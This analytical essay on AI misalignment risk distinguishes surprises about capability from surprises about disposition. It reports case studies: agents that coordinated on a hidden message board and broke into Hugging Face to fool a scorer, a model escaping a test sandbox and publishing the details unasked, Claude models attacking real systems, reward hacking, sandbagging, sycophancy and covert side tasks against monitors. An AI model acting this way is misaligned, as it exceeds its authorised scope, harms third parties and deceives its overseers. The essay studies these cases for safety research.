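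Soares is less clear about when developers become wrong about the system's dispositions. He says that the leap in capabilities will reveal its alignment to be shallow, which suggests that it never had the dispositions they thought it had. But he also says that greater competence is liable to break its alignment, which suggests that its dispositions change. In either case, the catastrophe requires the system to end up with dispositions its developers did not foresee and accept.

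His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this produced drives such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not start eating and having sex in order to spread their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

### Whether evolution is a good guide

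Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development does not share. A brain learns far faster than natural selection does, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass some of it on. Pope's rough calculation assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second over a generation of 20 years:

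$$2 \times 20 \times 365 \times 86{,}400 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost. AI companies don't waste their computing power in this way, so Pope sees no similar reserve for an AI system to unlock. He compares drawing lessons about AI from this part of evolution to worrying that all cars will explode because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps.

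Pope also rejects the lesson about condoms. Pope argues that people today learned their values in modern surroundings, so they are more like the product of a new training run than like ancient humans moved to a new environment. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour would then be poor evidence about what a single trained AI will do in a new situation.

He accepts that AI could still advance very quickly, for example if AI systems start improving AI research, but expects most alignment techniques to survive this. He lists eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and doubts that any of the advances would ruin any of the techniques. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary progress. But the advances include better-tuned training settings and more efficient use of memory, and Soares is worried about a different kind of leap.

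Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI, but tries to defend the conclusion drawn from it with a story. A minor goddess called Ev designs humans and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where they do well. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Humans still have the same drives, but they have invented options she never considered and use them to satisfy those drives in ways she did not want.

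The story resembles the three-option model, in which new options exposed a flaw in an unchanged goal. Ev knew the drives she had given people but not how they would rank ice cream, so her surprise is about dispositions, although inventions caused it. Byrnes thinks the same could happen with AI that can come up with ideas, judge which are good and keep building on the results without human help. He thinks the models publicly available at the start of 2025 could do little of this. The new attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK suggests that later models can at least come up with ideas and judge them in some fields, but it does not show that they can build up knowledge over many years as humans have.

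Other critics argue that alignment generalises *further* than capability. As Byrnes summarises their view, people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, knows he is against making a super-plague even though he does not know how to make one. An AI could learn this preference from people and apply it to abilities that no human has. Byrnes finds this persuasive if the AI is firmly motivated to respect such preferences, but he doubts that the motivation would last as the AI kept developing new ideas. He is more hopeful about AI that people supervise closely, because they can give feedback on each new option as it appears.

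Progress so far cannot settle the dispute. Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills improved sharply, and Anthropic still described it as its best-aligned model. That counts mildly against Soares, who says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he did not say which levels, and he does not find good results on alignment tests very reassuring because he expects them before the leap. He admits that, on his view, sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He may be right, but this makes his premise very hard to test in advance. Developers who see a sudden leap in ability should treat it as a reason to test the system's dispositions again, not as proof that alignment has failed.

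### Motives inside a conditional

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is about capability, so a capability surprise would be good evidence for it. The second needs a claim about motives, although it mentions only power and destruction. Without that claim, it would commit the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy of assuming that an AI will do something because it can.

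In the earlier formula for risk, the second premise covers both the chance of a harmful disposition and the chance that safeguards fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recognise this when they describe how humanity might survive. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to do so. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the goals will be safe and, if they are not, a 50% chance that people will stop the AI. The second premise is only 25% likely, even if the first is certain.

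To support the case for misalignment catastrophe, one has to show that powerful AI would probably have goals that conflict with human survival, that those goals would be strong enough to make it act, and that people would fail to stop it. Goal misgeneralisation makes it more likely that an AI has a wrong goal, but a wrong goal can be harmless, as when a game-playing agent collects more keys than it needs. Instrumental convergence might explain how a wrong goal leads to conflict, provided that the AI has a strong enough tendency to seek power. The sharp left turn might explain why alignment would fail just as the AI became too powerful to stop. Each of these arguments adds something missing from the inference that unexpected capabilities lead to catastrophe, and each is open to dispute.

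Other recent accounts state the two parts explicitly. In a 2023 talk, Garfinkel listed dangerous capabilities and misalignment as separate threats. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also separates capability from propensity. This separation lets readers accept the evidence for one part without accepting the other.

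## Cases in which abilities, goals or both surprised developers

If what a system can do and what it tends to do are separate, developers should sometimes be right about one and wrong about the other. The closest case to a surprise about ability alone is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, though it is unclear how much this surprised Anthropic. There is better evidence of surprises about behavior alone. At least twice in 2025, people who knew what a model could do were badly wrong about how it would behave.

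### A model trained to write insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published an experiment on GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as they had intended. But it also said in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

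*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the control conditions, where the training examples contained either secure code or insecure code that the user had requested to teach a class about security. The models trained on the classroom requests also practised writing insecure code, but only the models that had practised slipping it to an unsuspecting user turned hostile in other conversations. Coding skill therefore can't explain the difference in their behaviour.

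We also know what other researchers expected, which is rare. Before publishing, the team showed them a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Developers already knew that GPT-4o could write a sentence about enslaving humanity, so this is a case where they foresaw a system's capability but not its disposition.

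This result has limits. The model answered normally most of the time, and the effect was much weaker in some other models. The researchers had also deliberately trained it to do something harmful, so they were surprised only by how far the bad behaviour spread. Still, the experiment suggests that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves everywhere else, and that the change can depend on details of the training examples that have nothing to do with the skill being taught.

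### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder surprise with the same model. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and praising bad ideas. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The specified goal therefore included pleasing users in the moment, while the intended goal was to help them. OpenAI had expected people to like the model better, and a small user trial seemed to confirm this. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly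 off. OpenAI released it anyway, and none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured sycophancy.

Flattery requires no new ability, so this case belongs in the same cell as emergent misalignment. The flattery surprised the people who approved the release more than it surprised the testers who had felt uneasy. The model was misaligned by Carlsmith's definition, because its unwanted behaviour came from a faulty objective. But nothing in the episode resembled power-seeking, and the model did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing the update within days.

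### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program and a particular flaw in it, and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

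Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software service. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not lead to the flag. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. So they set out to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

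Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
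| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test never did, so any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated answer. The attack therefore depended on a false belief, but that belief doesn't explain the agents' aim. An agent with the same goal as OpenAI would have reported that its task was impossible.

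The agents generally understood that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% took part. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

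### Who was surprised by the agents

OpenAI had more warning than the word "surprise" suggests. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. According to OpenAI, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face.

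Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. She was surprised by the large teams, the multiple message boards, the sustained attempts to falsify records of the agents' work, and how much the agents helped each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would be useful to the others.

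This helpfulness makes it difficult to say how much of the surprise was about ability. OpenAI expected some hacking skill from each agent, but it had not planned for what they could do together. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But the group had these abilities only because its members tended to share what they found. Testing one agent's skill or tendencies would have missed them. The case belongs in the cell where developers foresee neither capability nor disposition, and the unexpected disposition to share helped to cause the unexpected capability.

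### Whether the agents were only too persistent

OpenAI gives a less alarming explanation, attributing the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that would not give up, and messages that drew other agents in. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

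OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to training. It had asked one agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time anyway, and received a reward for completing the task. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model also trained while agents were already using an improvised message board. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating spread from exercises that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

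Several readers of the investigation favoured a similar account. One commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help complete a task. Another reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, argued that a hacking test with so many impossible tasks was a major cause and that OpenAI should stop using it.

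All of this may be true without making the agents aligned. Persistence explains how far they went, but not why they pursued a passing score by means they knew their user had not allowed. If they had been equally persistent in pursuing what OpenAI had asked for, they would have kept looking for a way to use the given flaw, or would have said that there wasn't one. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already attributed simpler cheating to misalignment, because the systems knew that users did not want them to cheat and did it anyway. So over-persistence is a misaligned disposition when it includes a willingness to override known limits.

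The milder reading is a better objection to the further inference that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had plans for the world beyond the test. Wijk and colleagues found little evidence of either. The agents often tried to avoid automatic security checks, but they reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, it first asked the board, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agents were very interested in login details and infrastructure, but mostly as a way to learn about the scorer.

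Some agents damaged their own chances to help strangers with their tasks, which fits the milder reading less well because an agent that cared only about its own task would not do this. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have given up little by helping. But others passed on their notes before they finished, and the projects continued after the agents that had started them were gone. The group behaved as if it had a long-term goal, though no single agent needed one. A group like this could therefore meet Carlsmith's condition about caring for long enough to want power, even if its members individually did not.

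Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it is hard to say what the distance measures. Her more specific worry is easier to assess. The agents put great effort into deceiving an automatic scorer and very little into deceiving people, and she sees no reason why similar agents could not put the same effort into deceiving people.

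The agents' motives remain uncertain. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. A month later, Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60% of the agents they sampled were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records, though they found the two motives often hard to separate. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not run experiments on the research model to test what it would have done if the tasks had been possible.

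### Mythos Preview's extra step

Anthropic described a smaller incident when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. A researcher had asked an early version of the model to try to escape a closed test environment and to send a message if it succeeded. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites.

The escape and the publication belong in different columns of the four-cell table. The escape showed an ability that the model used on request, and a fairly surprising one if the people who built the environment expected it to contain the model. Publishing the details reflected a tendency to act without being asked, since an obedient model with the same skill would have stopped after sending the message.

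On the milder reading, the model was trying too hard to prove that it had succeeded. That is plausible, because the researcher had asked for a demonstration and the posts demonstrated the escape very well. Anthropic does not want a model that tends to overdo assignments, but that tendency is very different from a plan to escape control. We also can't tell from a single episode how common it is. Anthropic later classified other conduct of Mythos Preview, such as searching a computer for users' login details, as reckless.

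### Claude on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published a closer study of Claude's motives in four incidents in which it had reached real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises to run offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, found no other incidents as severe, and examined three of the four in depth.

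| Model | What it concluded about its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | They were a copy of the entire internet | Broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real |
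| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted records |

In July, Anthropic said that these cases were closer to operational failures. Claude kept calling its surroundings a simulation, so it seemed to have made an honest mistake. By September the company had changed its mind and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

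Its experiments on Mythos 5 show why. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of cases, so it mostly failed to make a distinction that it was able to make.

The researchers also replayed the incident with changes, such as adding stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the software. The share of replays in which its output mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely as before to go ahead. It abandoned that route only when a message told it outright that the system was live and not a copy. Reminding it which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model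 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

These results complicate Carlsmith's distinction between a bad belief and a bad objective, because Mythos 5 may have had both. The experiments suggest that its goal of finishing the task contributed to its mistake by leading it to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue. If so, better evidence alone would not have corrected the mistake. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and treats it as a form of misalignment, along with recklessness, the tendency to press on with a task even when that could cause harm.

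Recklessness in this sense means over-persistence, so Anthropic accepts the milder reading but still counts the behaviour as misaligned. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A system that stops when someone clearly tells it to is less dangerous than one that resists, although nobody was there to tell it to stop during the incidents. The replays are also limited as evidence because they start partway through a record in which the model has already been behaving badly, and it may partly be continuing that pattern.

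Anthropic expected these models to be good at hacking, since that was what it was testing. It had also seen milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but its checks before release did not reveal that they could be this severe. The incidents therefore fit best in the cell where developers foresee the capability but not the disposition. Anthropic's most consequential mistake was believing that the exercise was offline, which was an error about the test setup rather than the models' capabilities or dispositions. Without it, the same models would presumably have attacked only simulated targets.

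The incidents also allow a rough comparison of dispositions among models of similar ability. Anthropic considers the internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, but the research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and eventually stopped. This is weak evidence of a difference in disposition, because the research model continued the attack in most replays. A rebuilt version of the exercise provides more reliable evidence. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement. If so, newer models need not be more reckless, although 30% is still a high rate.

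### Measuring tendencies apart from abilities

A handful of incidents cannot show how capability and disposition are related in general. For that, researchers have to measure both across many models.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models would do with dangerous abilities they do not yet have. They gave each model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, a safe one and a harmful one that came with an explicit warning. Because using a tool takes no special skill, the choice reflects the model's tendencies more than its ability. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy. They wrote 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication, and combined each separately with six kinds of pressure to make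 5,874 tests.

Among the leading models Sehwag and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool most often under pressure, 79% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so least often. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% of the time when the names sounded innocent, although the tools and warnings were otherwise the same. The researchers also report that models' general capability was "largely decoupled" from their propensity to choose harmful tools.

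This is the most direct support so far for treating abilities and goals as separate, but it is easy to overinterpret. The table below uses invented figures for four models from two companies.

| Model | Ability | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, older | 1 | 10% |
| Company A, newer | 2 | 20% |
| Company B, older | 3 | 5% |
| Company B, newer | 4 | 15% |

Across these four models, the correlation between ability and harmful choices is exactly zero. Yet each company's newer model is both more capable and more harmful than its older one. Comparing models across companies can hide this change within each company, which a developer needs to know about to predict what its next model will do. Differences in safety training also blur the comparison, as they did in the studies of cheating.

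The test also puts models in an unusual position, because the safe tool never works, and the scores depend on how much pressure the researchers apply. The scores may therefore reflect how a model behaves under pressure more than how it would behave in ordinary use. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also under pressure from an impossible task.

The UK AI Security Institute tackled this problem by measuring changes in behaviour instead of overall rates. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, put 23 language models in 11 simulated situations where they could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the situations independently and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted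 the formula

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model misbehaves, $b$ is a baseline for that model and situation, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. The left-hand side is the odds of misbehaviour. A feature with a $c$ of about 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to about 50%.

Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that misbehaves to achieve something. They included a threat to replace the system, a conflict between its goals and people's, and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less to such a system or matter for other reasons. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well, and the strategic features did not become more or less important in more capable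 models.

More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the behaviour in the situation with the largest effect may have been harmless. There, Anthropic's models had mostly failed to send an urgent email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification. The models misbehaved about as much whether or not misbehaviour would achieve anything. This should have mattered a lot if they were misbehaving as a means to an end, so the result is weak evidence against applying instrumental convergence to these models. It is weak because the hints about what would work were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

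Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour at first and had to adjust the situations until some appeared. This can easily produce false results. If a team keeps changing a test in which a model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall because everything else was tuned to work with the threat in place. The researchers reduced this problem by making their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They could do little about another problem, which was that some models said they thought they were in a test.

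Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had more success at prediction, though with milder tendencies. They estimated the strength of a model's tendency from one set of questions and used the estimate to predict its behaviour on tasks they had held back. One of their examples shows why a tendency may go unnoticed. Suppose a system has to pick the pot with more money but slightly prefers red. It will pick a blue pot holding $200 over a red pot holding $100, but if the blue pot holds only $101, it will pick the red one. A developer who tested only the first choice would conclude that the system had no colour preference.

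Dangerous tendencies could stay hidden in the same way until a system encounters a situation that brings them out, and a more capable system can get itself into situations that its predecessors never reached. Tests of isolated agents could not have measured how OpenAI's agents would treat a thousand other agents, because OpenAI's agents first had to find a way to reach the others. Anthropic had never given Claude a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the exercise's intended limits. It has since added one to its tests and expects that other gaps remain.

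## Misalignment risk without surprise about goals

Suppose Anthropic's tests showed exactly what Claude tends to do, and the company disliked some of it but released the model anyway. Claude would be misaligned, and nobody at the company would be surprised. This is a problem for the view that only surprising tendencies can support an argument from misalignment. Even if unexpected capabilities aren't enough for such an argument, it doesn't follow that unexpected tendencies are necessary.

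### Releasing a system with a known fault

Carlsmith asks in his 2021 report why anyone would deploy a system that will seek power in ways they do not want. Most industries don't knowingly release products that behave so badly. People would not fly if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, and nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed the cat. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more. Carlsmith therefore doubts that developers will intentionally release a system that blatantly misbehaves, which would be of little use to them.

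He worries more about systems that are both useful and dangerous. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, that would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping humans, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food. This risk doesn't require anyone to be wrong about what the chimpanzees want. Even people who knew the chimpanzees' goals and the danger they posed would be tempted to use them in a pandemic, and a candidate who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it.

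Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Surprise matters only to the beliefs, and the costs and benefits can lead to a bad decision without it. As an invented example, suppose a company worth $100 billion correctly believes that its new system has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and that releasing it would earn $5 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for the world. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it expects to come out $4 billion ahead. If 50 companies each took an independent risk of this size, the chance of at least one disaster would be

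$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$$

Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that would have tested its system for another six months may release it now if a rival is about to release something similar. The rival may then cut its own tests. As more companies and governments become able to build such systems, the chance that at least one will be reckless also grows. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. Drug companies compete fiercely too, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits seem to stop them from abandoning safety.

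Developers may also see a bad tendency but not believe that it matters, perhaps because they expect it to appear only rarely or expect to contain it when it does. If they are wrong, they will be surprised by how their safeguards performed or by the amount of damage, but not by the tendency itself.

Even a company that takes these dangers seriously can find reasons to keep up with its rivals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he wants to show other companies how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. Amodei also lists safety measures that cost the company money, including a delay to Mythos, so Anthropic does not always give in to the pressure to release.

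### A fault that Anthropic disclosed

Mythos Preview is a mild example of a release with a known fault. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model in April, disclosed that the model sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic was already using the model heavily and gave a small group of customers access.

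Anthropic went ahead because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own, and all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. It had since added training exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra access or destroying things to get around an obstacle. The company judged that the remaining tendency to do this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm.

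The history of those earlier versions is less reassuring. Anthropic staff had used them extensively, and some outside customers had tried them. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed the model internally. So the same tendency surprised Anthropic early on, though the company knew of the fault by April. The release shows that a safety-minded company will deploy a model with a disposition it dislikes, but this is only weak evidence that the company would deploy a model it expected to seek power.

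An argument for misalignment catastrophe therefore needs a surprise about the system's dispositions only if it has to explain why a careful developer would deploy a dangerous system. A careful developer here means one that would hold the system back if it knew what the system would do. If the developer is reckless or under enough pressure, the incentives Carlsmith describes can explain why it deploys the system.

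### Ignorance instead of surprise

A developer can be careful about every possibility it thinks of and still overlook others, as did the team that never considered whether its agents might exchange messages. The developer then has no expectation about them for the system to violate, but this doesn't make the system any safer.

Even when developers do have expectations, the size of the surprise is a poor guide to the risk. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability $p$ as

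$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

If two developers each find a bad disposition, and one had put the chance at one in a thousand while the other had put it at 50%, the surprise is about 10 bits for the first and one bit for the second. If both estimates were reasonable given the evidence each developer had, the less surprised developer had accepted a chance 500 times as high.

Any developer would find it hard to justify a confident expectation at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI would try to escape or undermine people's control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists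 can judge it.

A better requirement is that developers do not know the system's dispositions. This includes developers who are confident but wrong as well as those who have no idea. The exception is known faults, where developers do know the dispositions and the argument depends on their incentives.

Not knowing a system's dispositions is much more common than being surprised by them, and a critic could object that it is too common to be worrying. Nobody knows everything a new chess program tends to do, but people don't need to know, because a chess program can't do anything terrible. Developers of more general systems have often relied on the same reassurance.

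### Safety that depends on inability

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it were inclined to. Developers can use one in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe, work out which abilities each would require, and test the system for them. They can then rule out any way that requires an ability the system lacks.

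The great advantage of this argument is that it works without any knowledge of the system's goals. The risk from misalignment can never be higher than the chance that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe:

$$\text{risk} \le P(C)$$

If tests show that $P(C)$ is at most 0.001, the risk is at most 0.001 too, even if the system would destroy humanity given the opportunity. Suppose the developers then discover that the system is much more capable than they thought, and raise $P(C)$ to 0.9. The upper limit on the risk also rises to 0.9, which is too high to be reassuring. The developers have learned nothing new about the system's goals, but not knowing them is now dangerous because they can no longer count on the system being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

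Developers may not know whether a system has bad goals, and that may be acceptable while they believe it is too weak to do serious harm. If the system turns out to be more capable than they expected, they can no longer rely on its weakness, even though the surprise doesn't show that its goals are bad. This is the most important way a capability surprise can contribute to an argument from misalignment.

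It is also becoming harder to show what models cannot do. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. The model still made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in open-ended research. With some further evidence from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion is much weaker evidence of inability than a test the model clearly failed. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research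 were getting harder to measure as they improved.

### What Mythos Preview could not do secretly

Anthropic's April report shows how an inability argument can weaken as models improve. The report covers harm that a model causes by acting on its own against Anthropic's wishes, and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It lists six ways a model could cause such harm, including hiding flaws in code to help a future misaligned model, corrupting the data for training later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. Each of these causes harm only if the model attempts it and succeeds.

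Anthropic no longer argues that Mythos Preview lacks the technical skill. It thinks the model may be capable of every task involved, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. Its remaining argument is that the model could not do these things secretly and without practice. That would require the model to reason about a plan without writing the reasoning where people could read it, keep a secret, and recognise a good moment to act.

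Mythos Preview did badly at most of this. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. With long written reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. When the researchers told it to act only if confident of success, it attempted just one task and succeeded in about 35% of its attempts. This may have been a coincidence, because the same instruction lowered its success rate on the side tasks it attempted in another test. In long conversations with an AI investigator, it couldn't reliably keep a password secret. It was also worse than its predecessors at performing an action at a specified low rate, which a model might do to avoid detection.

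Whether 3.8% is reassuring depends on what happens after a failure. If the first failed attempt gets the model caught and stopped, its chance of succeeding is 3.8%. If nobody notices, or nobody acts, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

$$1 - 0.962^{100} \approx 98\%$$

So the inability argument works only with good monitoring. Anthropic said the evidence gave it moderate confidence that its monitoring would detect the actions required for most of the six routes.

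Anthropic also admits several weaknesses in its tests. They do not closely match the harmful tasks it is worried about, and they may be too hard in one respect, because the researchers have to write the secret into the model's instructions, where it is easy to give away. The model might also be failing on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because success at the secret side tasks has risen in a plausible way from one generation of models to the next. But in one test of research skill, Mythos Preview obtained several unfairly good results and submitted one of the lower-scoring ones to look less suspicious.

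This last problem affects inability arguments in general, which were appealing because they didn't require developers to know what a system wanted. A test measures ability only if the system is trying, and whether it tries depends on its dispositions. Developers therefore can't entirely avoid asking what the system wants, especially when they are testing for an ability to deceive.

The jump in ability also weakened Anthropic's direct evidence about the model's dispositions. The company had argued that its earlier models showed no sign of coherent, dangerous goals in use, and that similar training would probably produce similar models. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between earlier releases. Overall, it rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

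### METR's review of the next report

By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) still claimed that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but listed as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also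 led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

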